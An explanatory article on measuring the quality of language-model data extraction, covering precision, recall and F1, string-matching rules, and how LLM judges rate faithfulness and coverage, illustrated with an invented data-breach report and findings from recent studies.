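# Using a language model to judge extraction quality, and whether a model's stated confidence predicts it

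## What an extraction is and how its quality can be scored

Structured extraction is the task of reading a document and filling in a record with fixed fields. Clerks have long done this by hand, for example by reading an insurance claim and typing the policy number, date and amount into a database. Large language models now do a growing share of this work. The German central bank, for instance, has to check bond prospectuses, some of them hundreds of pages long, before it accepts a security as collateral. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig, 2026) tests language models on finding the currency, the principal amount and the other facts needed for that decision. Models make mistakes at this, and a wrong amount can't be recognized from the database entry alone, so anyone who relies on the output needs a way to score it.

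An extraction starts from a document and a schema, which is the list of fields to fill. Each field has a name, a type (text, number, yes or no) and a plain-language description of what belongs there. One schema usually serves every document of a kind, so a single invoice schema covers invoices from all vendors, even if they look different. The model that reads the document and fills in the fields is the extractor, and what it fills in for a field is an entry. An entry can include more than the value itself. In the central bank study, the entry for a principal amount has the prospectus's own wording ("up to 10.000,00€"), a tidied version ("up to EUR 10.000") and a quotation of the surrounding passage.

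When the document has no answer for a field, the correct output is null, an explicit marker that the field is empty. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule in its definition of the task. If a taxpayer left a box blank, for example, extracting a plausible number for it is an error.

Scoring also needs a reference record, a version of the same record that people have made or checked to supply the right answers (many papers call it "gold" or "ground truth"). Reference records take a lot of work. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, needed 67.9 hours of annotation for 35 documents, and 56 of those hours went to seven company filings with a 369-field schema. Reference records can also contain errors. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller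 (2026) found a public dataset that listed the date of an examination as somebody's date of birth.

### An example: the Larkfield report

Take an invented news report about a data breach.

> Larkfield Health, a chain of clinics, said an intruder had copied patient records from its billing server. The intruder got in on 2 March 2026 with a password phished from a contractor, and staff noticed on 14 March. The files held the names and insurance numbers of 48,200 patients. Larkfield notified the state attorney general on 28 March and hired the security firm Corvane to investigate. Larkfield expects the incident to cost $1.9 million. In an earlier breach, in 2023, a thief took a laptop holding the records of 3,100 patients.

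The schema has ten fields, all about the 2026 incident, and the report contains the answer to every one. The extractor returns eight entries and two nulls.

| Field | Reference record | Extractor's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Larkfield Health | Larkfield Health | right |
| Date of intrusion | 2026-03-02 | 2026-03-02 | right |
| Date of discovery | 2026-03-14 | 2026-03-14 | right |
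| Way in | phishing of a contractor | password stolen by phishing | right |
| System entered | billing server | billing server | right |
| Data taken | names, insurance numbers | null | missed |
| People affected | 48,200 | 3,100 | wrong: true only of the 2023 breach |
| Date regulator notified | 2026-03-28 | 2026-03-28 | right |
| Investigating firm | Corvane | null | missed |
| Expected cost | $1.9 million | $2.4 million | wrong: nowhere in the text |

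Errors that take a real fact from the wrong incident, like the 3,100, can be far more common than pure inventions like the $2.4 million. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) audited extractions from reports on cyberattacks and estimated that 65.6% of the false positives were background mentions, while 1.2% were candidates with no support in the text.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of returned entries that are right, here 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of facts in the reference record that the extractor got, here 6 out of 10, or 0.60. It is easy to raise one while lowering the other. An extractor that returned only "Larkfield Health" and nine nulls would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.10.

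F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This equals 2C / (M + G), where C is the number of right entries, M the number of returned entries and G the number of facts in the reference record. The Larkfield extraction scores 12/18, or 0.67. The one-entry extraction scores 2/11, or 0.18, whereas an ordinary average of its precision and recall would be a misleadingly high 0.55. People use the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers.

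These scores depend on how the scorer treats nulls. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *Beyond Exact Match*, leave nulls out of the returned entries when they compute precision, as the calculation above does. Zhang and colleagues count every single-valued field in the denominators of both precision and recall, so a null where the document has an answer lowers precision as well, and the same Larkfield record scores 0.60 on all three measures. When the answer is in the document, a wrong guess and a null lower the scores equally under Zhang and colleagues' rule, so an extractor does no worse by guessing. Under Dwivedi and Soni's rule, only the wrong guess lowers precision.

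Ferguson and colleagues want scorers to distinguish omissions from hallucinations (values absent from the source), because omissions leave true facts out of the database, while hallucinations add false ones. The reference record shows that 3,100 and $2.4 million both differ from the expected values, but a checker has to go back to the report to find that the 3,100 belongs to another incident and the $2.4 million to none.

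### Right fields and right records

Field accuracy is the share of fields that are right, including correct nulls. Document accuracy is the share of documents in which every field is right. The Larkfield record has a field accuracy of 0.60 and counts as a failure under document accuracy, as it would even with nine fields right.

Field accuracy and document accuracy can differ widely. On a benchmark task with 56 categories of personal data, Goh and Mueller measured a field accuracy of 0.979 for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, but a document accuracy of 0.460. More than half of its records contained at least one error, because an error rate of 0.021 over 56 fields comes to about 1.2 errors per record.

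If errors were independent, the chance of a record having none would be 0.979 to the power 56, or about 30%. The actual share of clean records is about 46%, so the errors cluster. They fall in about 54% of the records, at about 2.2 per record, whereas independent errors would fall in 70% of the records, at about 1.7 per record. Errors don't cluster on every task, however. On a seven-field financial task in the same benchmark, GPT-5's field accuracy was 0.949. At that accuracy, independent errors would leave 69% of records clean, and the measured share was 70%.

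Errors can cluster because a single misreading can affect many fields. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor to ExtractBench, describes a report of an investor's holdings with several later amendments. According to a note near the front, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces the earlier tables in full. An extractor that misses the note and copies the original table can get 308 of the 3,986 fields wrong and still have more than 92% right.

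Empty fields also widen the gap between the measures. In the sample record that Goh and Mueller print for the personal-data task, only 4 of the 56 fields have a value. A program that returned null for every field would get 52 of the 56 right, a field accuracy of 0.93.

The other is the sheer number of fields. In *RealDocBench* (2026), a benchmark with fewer than three answers per question on average, most systems lose between 5 and 17 percentage points when a question counts only if all its answers are right. In one group of *ExtractBench Pro* documents, which average about 5,500 values each, an extraction service reached an F1 of 99.7% and got 8 documents out of 22 entirely right. (The service belongs to LlamaIndex, the company behind the benchmark, but the contrast between its two scores does not depend on that.)

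On hard documents, newer models still have a much higher F1 than their share of perfect extractions. On the 100 documents in *ExtractBench Pro*, a deliberately difficult benchmark, a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra had an F1 of 96.3% and extracted 59 documents perfectly. One running Claude Opus 5.5 had an F1 of 93.1% and extracted 61 perfectly. A difference of two documents, with one run each, is too small to rank the agents, but a buyer who looked only at F1 would have thought Astra was clearly ahead.

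The right measure depends on how the record will be used. Field accuracy roughly indicates how much a reviewer will have to correct. Document accuracy shows how many records could have been accepted without correction. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) adds a document-level measure to F1 because field-level scores can stay high even when every document has a few small errors.

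### When comparing strings is enough

To compute any of the scores so far, someone must first decide which entries are right. The easiest way is to compare each entry with its reference value as strings and accept the entry if the two are identical.

Exact matching often fails for free text. Laskar, Jahan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction*, give the example of a drug that the reference record lists as "dex" and the extractor as "dexamethasone". Both names refer to the same drug, but exact matching rejects the answer. It also rejects "hepatic carcinoma" for "liver cancer". In the Larkfield record, "password stolen by phishing" does not match "phishing of a contractor", so the extractor has five right entries instead of six and its F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.56, even though the extraction is the same.

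Fuzzy matching, which accepts strings that are similar but not identical, is the usual fix. Dwivedi and Soni compared it with exact matching on 6,400 predictions of product attributes (brand, colour, size, material). Of the 3,172 predictions that failed the exact test, 737 passed the fuzzy one, such as "Queen size" for "Queen". Switching from exact to fuzzy matching raised F1 by 0.121 for GPT-4o-mini and by 0.109 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the two models differed by only 0.005 under fuzzy matching. The study shows that comparing F1 scores from two papers is of little use unless the papers matched strings in the same way. It does not show that the choice of model never matters, because both models are small, older and about equally strong.

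Dwivedi and Soni treat the 737 as correct answers that exact matching missed, and they agreed with the fuzzy verdict in all 50 cases they checked by hand. That seems generous, since their own examples include "Purple and silver" accepted as "Purple". Their fuzzy rule compares the shorter string with the best-fitting part of the longer one and accepts a similarity of 80 out of 100, so any string contained whole in the other scores 100. In the Larkfield record, the rule would accept "8,200" when the correct value is "48,200". It would also accept a discovery date of 2026-03-15 for 2026-03-14, because nine of the ten characters match.

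Dates and identifiers are better compared exactly, once their formatting has been standardized. Zhang and colleagues do this without a language model. They convert eight common date formats into one, collapse extra spaces, and then require an exact match, with a few declared exceptions. This works because they wrote each field description so that the document determines a single expected value, and because the reference record lists alternatives where more than one reading is defensible. Measurements need a tolerance instead. For a database of solar cells, *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) allows a voltage to be off by up to 0.01 volts.

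One record may therefore need several rules. Ferguson and colleagues write each field's rule into the schema. An identifier must match exactly, an amount must fall within a margin, and a name is compared by meaning, so "ABC Corp" can match "ABC Corporation". *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026), a study of real outage reports from cloud-computing providers, similarly uses exact matching for most names and categories, and similarity in meaning for sentence-length fields such as the root cause. In the Larkfield schema, the three dates and the number of people affected are the four clear candidates for exact matching, while "way in" needs to be compared by meaning.

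### Judges and stated confidence

Increasingly, another language model, called a judge, scores an extraction or decides whether to accept it. If the judge has the reference record, it decides whether the extracted wording and the reference wording mean the same thing. Hamotskyi and colleagues used a judge this way, and it gave full marks to "Schuldverschreibungen" (debt securities) where the reference had the German for "bearer bond". They had instructed it to treat subtypes as equivalent, and one term is a subtype of the other, though a lawyer might have wanted the two terms treated as different.

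A judge can also score an extraction without a reference record, using only the source document. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), the judge receives the document, the list of fields and the extracted values, and gives each field a score between 0 and 1. This method is more appealing because it works on new documents that have no reference record.

The judge's score is different from the extractor's own confidence. Many pipelines have the extractor state its confidence in each entry as it produces it; Qian had models use a scale from 0 to 100. The judge's score comes from a separate reading of the finished entry, even if the same model does both jobs. For the 3,100 patients, the extractor might report a confidence of 95, while a judge that checked the entry against the report and took the year into account might score it 0.1.

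Both numbers are easy to get and would be very useful if they were sound, but it is unclear whether the judge can be trusted or whether stated confidence predicts quality. The judge is also a language model, and it may accept the 3,100 for the same reason the extractor picked it, because the figure appears in the text. If stated confidence does predict quality, the $2.4 million would come with a lower confidence number than the $1.9 million would have.

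## Separating faithfulness, coverage and the other rating dimensions

A judge asked to rate the Larkfield extraction for "quality" from 1 to 10 has to answer several questions with one number. Two of these are whether the entries are true to the report and whether the record leaves anything out, and they require different searches. The judge can check the entries by looking for each one in the report, but to find omissions it has to go through the report and look for each fact in the record.

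### The dimensions and their denominators

Faithfulness is the share of returned entries that the source supports. The extractor returned eight entries for Larkfield, and the report supports seven of them. The 3,100 counts as supported because the report does describe a breach that affected 3,100 patients. Only the $2.4 million has no support, so faithfulness is 7/8, or 0.88.

Relevance is the share of supported entries that are about the right thing and are in the right field. The 3,100 fails because it belongs to the 2023 breach, so relevance is 6/7. An entry about the right incident also fails if it is in the wrong field, for example if the extractor gives 14 March, when staff noticed the intrusion, as the date of intrusion. Multiplying faithfulness by relevance gives precision: 7/8 × 6/7 = 6/8, the same 0.75 as before.

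A stricter judge might read the entry as a full claim, "the 2026 breach affected 3,100 people", and reject it as unsupported. Faithfulness would then be 6/8, and precision would still be 0.75. Either reading is defensible, but the instructions have to specify one, or two judges who agree about the facts will report different faithfulness scores. The looser reading is more informative for a developer, because an extractor that invents figures needs a different fix from one that confuses incidents. Confusing incidents was by far the more common fault in Qian's audit.

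Coverage is a form of recall. It is the share of the requested facts present in the source that the record also contains, which is 6/10 here. Calculating it requires the source document, because the extraction alone doesn't show how many of the requested facts were available. For example, the Larkfield record has a null for the investigating firm, which the report names, but it would have the same null if the report had never named one. No judge, however capable, can tell this omission from a correct null by looking only at the record.

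Some schemas also need a measure of specificity, the share of correct entries that are as detailed as the field requires. "Password stolen by phishing" is correct but omits that the password was a contractor's. If the schema requires that detail, specificity is 5/6. In *From archive to resource* (2026), a study of extraction from legacy documents, the judge marks such entries as partially correct, for example "Oral" when the curated value is "Oral Gavage" (dosing through a tube). The study then counts partial matches as true positives, so precision is the same whether a match is partial or full.

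Internal consistency is the share of applicable rules that the entries obey. In the Larkfield schema, the discovery date can't be earlier than the intrusion date, and the date the company notified the regulator can't be earlier than the discovery date. The three dates obey both rules. Ordinary code can check the rules without the source, but a consistent record may still be wrong, and the 3,100 breaks neither rule.

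| Dimension | Question | Denominator | Evidence needed | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the source support the entry? | returned entries | entry and source text | 7/8 |
| Relevance | Is it about the right incident, and in the right field? | supported entries | entry, field description, passage with its context | 6/7 |
| Specificity | Is it detailed enough? | right entries | entry, field description, passage | 5/6 |
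| Coverage | Does the record contain each fact asked for? | facts asked for and present in the source | whole document, schema, record | 6/10 |
| Internal consistency | Do the entries fit together? | rules that apply | record alone | 2/2 |

The denominator of coverage is the hardest to settle, because people disagree about what a document contains. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from 20 court judgments that two experts had also annotated. Its precision was 93.3% against either expert. Its recall was about 60% against one and 76% against the other, with no change in the extraction. (Part of the shortfall was deliberate, since the prompt asked for only the "one or two" main issues.)

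Coverage also depends on whether the extraction is compared with the original article or with the text that reached the extractor. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset of experiments on cold spray, a coating process, reports 86.25% recall for its extractor on 20 hand-labelled articles. Many of the missed experiments had results only in figures, which the text pipeline could not read, so they are omissions from the article but not from the extractor's input. A buyer of the dataset would want them counted as omissions, while a developer comparing two prompts probably would not.

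### What a single score hides

Suppose a more cautious extractor reads the Larkfield report and returns only the organisation, the date of intrusion and the date of discovery. All three are correct, so its faithfulness is 1.0, but its coverage is 0.3. Another extractor returns five correct entries and five nulls.

| Extractor | Entries returned | Right | Faithfulness | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
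|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Cautious | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Five entries | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The original extractor and the one with five entries have the same F1, but the original puts two false facts into the database and the other puts in none. Someone computing the average cost of a data breach would much prefer the second, which leaves the cost blank. A journalist looking for leads might prefer the first, since they will check everything anyway.

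A judge that checks only faithfulness would rate the cautious extractor as highly as the best possible one. Extractors often make few unsupported statements while missing a lot. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) used a small model to identify which calculation settings scientific papers report. Of the 475 fields the model filled in the final dataset, 473 had matching evidence in the text, but its recall was only about 70%.

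### Hard cases

It is sometimes unclear which definition applies to an entry. Several kinds of unclear case come up often enough that the instructions should specify in advance how to rate them.

The most common borderline case is a reasonable inference. If the Larkfield schema had a field for the number of days before discovery, the right entry would be 12. The report doesn't state that number, but it follows from the two dates, so a judge should accept it. "Motive: financial" may well be true, but nothing in the report establishes it. A workable rule is to accept an entry only if it must be true given the stated facts. *Self Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly looser rule and accepts "reasonable conclusions from stated facts".

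A null for a fact absent from the document enters neither the faithfulness denominator nor the coverage denominator, so an extractor gets no credit for it. If correct nulls matter, they need their own score, such as the share of nulls that are correct. They mattered in the study of calculation settings, which was meant to find what papers leave unreported. At most 47.0% of the settings the model flagged as unreported were really absent, so the model's omissions inflated the count of unreported settings.

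Ferguson and colleagues also distinguish an explicit null from a field missing from the output, which may only mean that the output stopped early.

Fields that take a list can contain duplicates. Suppose the extractor fills in "data taken" with names, patient names and insurance numbers. The source supports all three items, but the first two are the same fact. If both count as right, an extractor can raise its precision by repeating its safest entries. The scorer should match each fact in the reference record at most once, and either delete the extra copy before scoring or count it as wrong. If the extra copy counts as wrong, this list has a faithfulness of 3/3, a precision of 2/3 and a coverage of 2/2.

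An entry can also have a value that is faithful to the document but a quotation that doesn't support it, such as 48,200 alongside the sentence about the stolen laptop. It is best to score the value and the quotation separately, because a judge given only the quotation will reject the correct value, and a judge given only the document will pass a record whose quotation will mislead readers.

Coverage is harder to rate when the extractor merges facts. It might write "names and insurance numbers of 48,200 patients" under "data taken" and leave "people affected" null. The number is in the record, but a search for breaches affecting more than 10,000 people will miss it, so for a database, coverage should count a fact only when it is in its own field. It would be worse to add the two breaches together and report 51,300 people affected. Both numbers in that sum are in the report, so a judge that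 checks them one by one could accept a total that is true of neither incident.

Finally, the fact may be missing from the reference record. In *From archive to resource*, an extracted value with no curated counterpart counts as a false positive. Suppose the Larkfield reference record were missing the date the company notified the regulator. The extractor's correct date would then count as an error, and F1 would fall from 0.67 to 10/17, or 0.59. The judge in that study does put such values in a separate category, "No Curation and Extracted", so a person can find them and check them against the source.

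Such gaps are common. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinicians' reference notes with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger of the two collections, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Wrong reference values can be common too. Jones and colleagues reviewed 138 molecules where most of their extractions contradicted a curated database about whether the molecule enters the brain. The database was wrong for 98 molecules, the extractions were wrong for 10, and the literature was ambiguous for the other 30.

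### A five-part check on millions of records

Jones and colleagues made those extractions with Starling, a system that searches 22.5 million biomedical papers and turns what it finds into datasets. Its six datasets contain about 6.3 million records, each with a main entity (a drug, say), a main finding, some secondary fields and a supporting passage. A judge reads every record and keeps it only if it passes five tests:

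- The supporting passage is faithful to the paper.
- The record is within the scope of the task.
- The named entity is the subject of the claim.
- The main label is correct.
- The core claim agrees with the source.

The paper's main text says the last test checks whether the secondary fields match the passage. The rubric in the appendix instead covers the core claim, and it tells the judge not to consider whether the extractor chose the best field for a value, so an entry in the wrong field might pass.

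The scope and subject tests are forms of relevance, and the other three are forms of faithfulness. None measures coverage. The filter removes off-task, misattributed and distorted records but can't recover missing ones. If the same rule applied to the whole Larkfield record, it would discard the six correct entries along with the two wrong ones. Starling loses fewer correct findings this way because each of its records holds a single finding.

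The group does look for omissions at an earlier stage. Starling's agents sample papers that the search excluded and refine the search until they estimate that at most 15% of the excluded papers contain relevant evidence, or until they reach a limit on the number of searches. This checks for missed papers but doesn't measure how many findings the extractor missed in the papers it read.

The judge is a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained to reproduce GPT-5.4's verdicts on 5,000 extractions per task. To check the records it accepted, Jones and colleagues gave at least 3,000 of them per task to two larger models. Depending on the task, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 0.56% to 4.68% of these records, and GPT-5.4 rejected 5.06% to 7.78%. On oral bioavailability (how much of a swallowed drug reaches the bloodstream), GPT-5.4 rejected nine times as many as Opus. The dataset's estimated error rate therefore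 depends heavily on which model judges the records.

Six people also reviewed 50 extractions on each of two tasks. On the 20 that they all saw, the judge agreed with them 95.8% of the time on one task and 92.0% on the other, about as often as they agreed with each other. But the reviewers passed 97.3% and 94.0% of extractions, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them about as often as this one did.

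### Does one impression colour every score?

Defining the dimensions separately helps only if the judge follows the definitions. Psychologists have known since the 1920s that people who rate others on several traits tend to let a general impression influence every rating, which they call the halo effect. In extraction, a judge might give a record a high coverage score because its eight entries are neat and fluently worded.

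*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a severe failure to separate rating criteria. Four models compared chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, all in one pass. The scores on most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the five scores carried little more information than one. The judges were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two open reasoning models, all much weaker than current models.

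However, scores can be highly correlated without a halo effect. Strong models tend to write answers that are both more correct and more complete, so even a perfect judge would give correlated scores. Correlated criteria can also each add information. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria had correlations between 0.45 and 0.74, yet each contributed something distinct to the decision to accept or reject a report.

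Other studies have found very low correlations between dimensions. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), five LLM judges scored 86 pieces of work on two groups of three dimensions, and no correlation within either group exceeded 0.21. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), people and a model reviewed feedback written for students. The people's scores on several dimensions were positively correlated, while most of the model's were nearly uncorrelated. Correlations near zero are encouraging, but they would also result from random scoring or from a dimension on which almost everything gets full marks.

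Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, uses a better measure of halo. Twelve models graded 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, competency difficulty and each judge's general severity, and defined halo as the correlation that remained between the sub-scores. It averaged 0.26 across the judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. When six of the cheaper models scored each competency in a separate call, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six.

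The judges may be no worse than people in this respect. They were compared with trained human raters on two sets of English essays. On the first set, the judges' median halo was 0.19, and the human raters' values were 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human values were 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question open, because an earlier comparison on different essays suggested the opposite and the measure depends heavily on how it is calibrated.

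Agreement with people on each dimension doesn't rule out a halo effect either. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) studied the grading of second-language writing. Models' overall scores sometimes tracked the official scores for a single aspect better than models' scores for that aspect did. The same was true of a human rater, whose overall scores had a correlation of 0.763 with the official complexity scores, compared with 0.737 for the rater's own complexity scores. A judge's coverage scores could likewise match people's fairly well even if the judge never looked for omissions.

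The studies make a halo likely enough to test for, but they give no typical size to assume for extraction, and none of them scored structured records. The review *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that judges often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. Such a judge might count an omission as a lack of faithfulness, which would blur faithfulness and coverage even without a halo.

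### Separate calls and separate inputs

The simplest remedy is to ask about one dimension per call. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Who Judges the Judge?* for groundedness (roughly, faithfulness), relevance and completeness. They also train a separate model for each judge and dimension to predict when the judge will agree with experts, so they don't assume that a judge that is reliable on groundedness is also reliable on completeness.

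Sunkavalli's experiment is the best evidence that separate calls reduce the halo. They may improve accuracy less. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three fast, cheap LLM judges on 5,003 text-criterion pairs, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. The choice did not change their main conclusions about how the judges compared with cheaper classifiers. Separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria, but the total cost rises by much less.

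Even with separate calls, the judge's overall impression of the extraction can still affect every rating if each call includes everything. It therefore seems sensible to restrict the inputs as well. To rate faithfulness, the judge needs one entry and the source text, without the rest of the record. To rate relevance, it also needs the field's description and enough context to see which incident the passage is about. To rate coverage, the judge should first identify what the document contains, which it can do without seeing the extraction.

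### Listing the facts before looking for them

Coverage needs more than a separate judge call. Fox and colleagues tested judges on AI-written notes of medical consultations. They corrected the notes against the transcripts, then made copies with one fault each. In 293 copies a fact was missing, and in 202 a statement was added or altered. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.50.

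Eight simple judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Asking the judges to check completeness as well as faithfulness mostly made them more likely to flag any note. When the judge answered yes or no, it flagged 40.3% of notes with omissions, up from 9.6%, but also 31.8% of correct notes, up from 8.9%.

Splitting the rating into dimensions didn't solve the problem. A judge that scored several named dimensions, each as an open question about the whole note, reached only 0.57 on omissions. Fox and colleagues think this is because "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to look up. The model can compare an invented dose in the note with the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves no text in the note to check.

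Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one helped detect omissions. A crude version with about 62 facts per consultation scored 0.82 on omissions, but it was useless as an alarm. No real note includes every detail, so it flagged 98.7% of correct notes. A more careful pipeline extracts the important facts without seeing the note, drops weak or repeated ones, grades the rest by severity and then checks whether the note includes each one. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. A single prompt with the same procedure and room to reason caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The best of the eight simple designs caught 8.3% and wrongly flagged 6.5%.

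So even the best method missed more than 60% of the flawed notes. The simple judges ran without reasoning, which probably hurt their results. When Fox and colleagues repeated one design with a Gemini model that always reasons, it caught about 20% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate below 4%. It was still much better at spotting added and altered statements than omissions.

Extraction with a fixed schema should be easier to judge than this, because the schema lists what to look for and every null is visible. For the Larkfield record, the judge can check, for each of the two nulls, whether the report answers that field. One such question is "Does the report name a firm hired to investigate?" If it does, the judge can quote the phrase that names it. Fields that take lists are more like the clinical notes. To check whether "names, insurance numbers" is complete, the judge has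 to list every kind of data the report mentions and compare the two lists.

### Testing the separation with planted faults

Statistics computed from a judge's own scores can't show whether the judge distinguishes between the dimensions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the related point that the reliability coefficients Feuer and colleagues report depend partly on how much the scored samples differ in quality. Finding out where a judge errs requires cases with known answers.

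A direct way to get them is to take a correct record, add one error and see which scores change. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, requires each kind of change to have a declared effect on the verdict. For the Larkfield reference record, if "data taken" and "system entered" both accept lists, the declarations might be as follows.

| Change to the correct record | Faithfulness | Relevance | Coverage |
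|---|---|---|---|
| Add "bank details" to data taken | falls | holds | holds |
| Add the laptop stolen in 2023 to system entered | holds | falls | holds |
| Replace "Corvane" with null | holds | holds | falls |
| Replace $1.9 million with $2.4 million | falls | holds | falls |

The last change, replacing a right value with a wrong one, is a poor test of separation, though it is the most obvious one to try. It adds a false fact and removes a true one, so faithfulness and coverage should both fall. A tester who expected only faithfulness to fall would mistake the correct drop in coverage for a halo effect. Adding and deleting entries are cleaner tests.

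*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) applies this design to models that review scientific papers. It plants faults in a paper's contribution, soundness or presentation and records the change in every score. It counts a score as unchanged only if the difference is statistically insignificant and the score also passes an equivalence test. The equivalence test matters because, with a few dozen records, even a sizeable halo effect can fail to reach significance.

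The judge should also name the fault it finds. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) compares the type of error planted in a radiology report with the type the judge names. Judging in two passes instead of one shifted the mistakes from some error types to others but did not eliminate them. A judge that lowers the right score for the wrong reason will fail in some other case, and its explanation is often the only evidence of the faulty reasoning.

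Planted faults also need checking. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The others often failed because the fact was still there in different words. Similarly, the name Corvane might remain in a record's free-text summary after someone blanks the investigating firm field. The test should also include untouched records, because a judge that always reports something missing would pass every test for omissions.

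## Setting up the judge and writing its rubric

Setting up a judge means deciding which texts it reads, how much of the record each verdict covers, what answers it may give and what instructions it follows, including the rubric (the written criteria for each answer). All of these choices affect the scores, even if the model stays the same. *PReMISE* (2026), a study of judges for open-ended answers, treats the rubric as part of the measuring instrument because a new rubric changes what a fixed judge measures.

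### What the judge reads

Judging is easiest when the judge compares an entry with a reference value. In *From archive to resource*, the judge receives the extracted value, the curated value and the field's description, but not the study report. It only has to decide whether two short texts mean the same thing. The prompts are short and cheap to run, but a wrong curated value leads to a wrong verdict.

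A judge that reads the source instead can score extractions from any document. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to check 3,942 records of experiments on breaking down PET, a common polyester. GPT-5.6 Luna had extracted the records from 561 papers. For each record, the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, read the paper's full text, compared every field with it, and accepted or rejected the record. It accepted 67.5% of the records.

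In an earlier review of 112 records, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 85.7%. The review included every record on which the judge and a string-matching program had disagreed, but only a sample of those on which they had agreed. Difficult records were therefore overrepresented, and agreement on ordinary records is probably higher.

Judging without a reference is harder, at least for older models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Baysan, Uysal and colleagues (2025) tested judges on search-query parsing, which turns a query such as "red BMW under 500,000 TL" into a category, filters, a location and keywords. Two Gemini 1.5 models scored the output of an LLM-based parser. Without a reference, their scores had rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.45 with a person's scores. With the reference parse in the prompt, the correlations rose to 0.90 and 0.86. Laskar and colleagues found a similar gap when judges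 counted the correct relations in biomedical extractions. GPT-4o-mini had a typical counting error of 0.73 with the reference, while the larger GPT-4o had an error of 1.53 without it on the same extractions.

If a team validates its judge with the reference in the prompt and then removes the reference to score new documents, the measured agreement with people no longer applies, because the judge now has a harder task. In the PET study, the judge also worked without a reference in the test.

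A judge can also receive both the source and the reference, as in Laskar and colleagues' main experiments. When the reference has gaps, the judge can still check the extractor's value against the source. The instructions must specify which text the judge should follow when the two disagree. This should usually be the source, and the judge should flag the reference value for correction.

Two scores for the same extraction can also come from different methods. *RxnMiner* (2026), which extracts chemical reactions from figures, uses a judge to measure precision and fixed rules applied to a reference to measure recall. The judge therefore doesn't have to look for omissions, which judges are bad at finding. However, the judge and the rules may use different criteria for a correct reaction, so precision and recall aren't fully comparable.

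The judge should normally receive the whole source document. A judge that received only the words "3,100 patients" would accept the Larkfield entry, because the words that place the laptop theft in 2023 come earlier in the sentence. In a chemistry paper, a temperature in the methods section or a table footnote may apply to a dozen experiments reported elsewhere in the paper.

The version of the document the judge reads also matters. If the extractor and the judge both read text from the same PDF converter, and the converter has moved a number into the wrong column, the judge will confirm the error. In *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judges read the original PDFs. The system that produced each extraction was also hidden from them, which is a sensible precaution whenever a judge compares systems.

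### What one verdict covers

A verdict can cover a whole record, a field or a single entry in a list. The study by Laskar and colleagues shows how badly a judge can do when it has to give one verdict on everything.

Eight models judged relations, such as the one between a drug and its side effect, that five other models had extracted from three collections of biomedical texts. Each judge was given the text, the reference relations and the extracted relations. It then returned the number of correct relations and the total number extracted, and its answer counted as right only if both numbers matched a person's. Seven of the eight judges were right less than 50% of the time on every collection. The best judge, GPT-4o-mini, was right 48%, 59% and 53% of the time on the three collections.

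Many of the mistakes were counting errors. In one case, an extractor had listed two drugs with six side effects each, which makes twelve relations, but GPT-4o-mini counted six. It also marked five of them correct, while a person marked eight.

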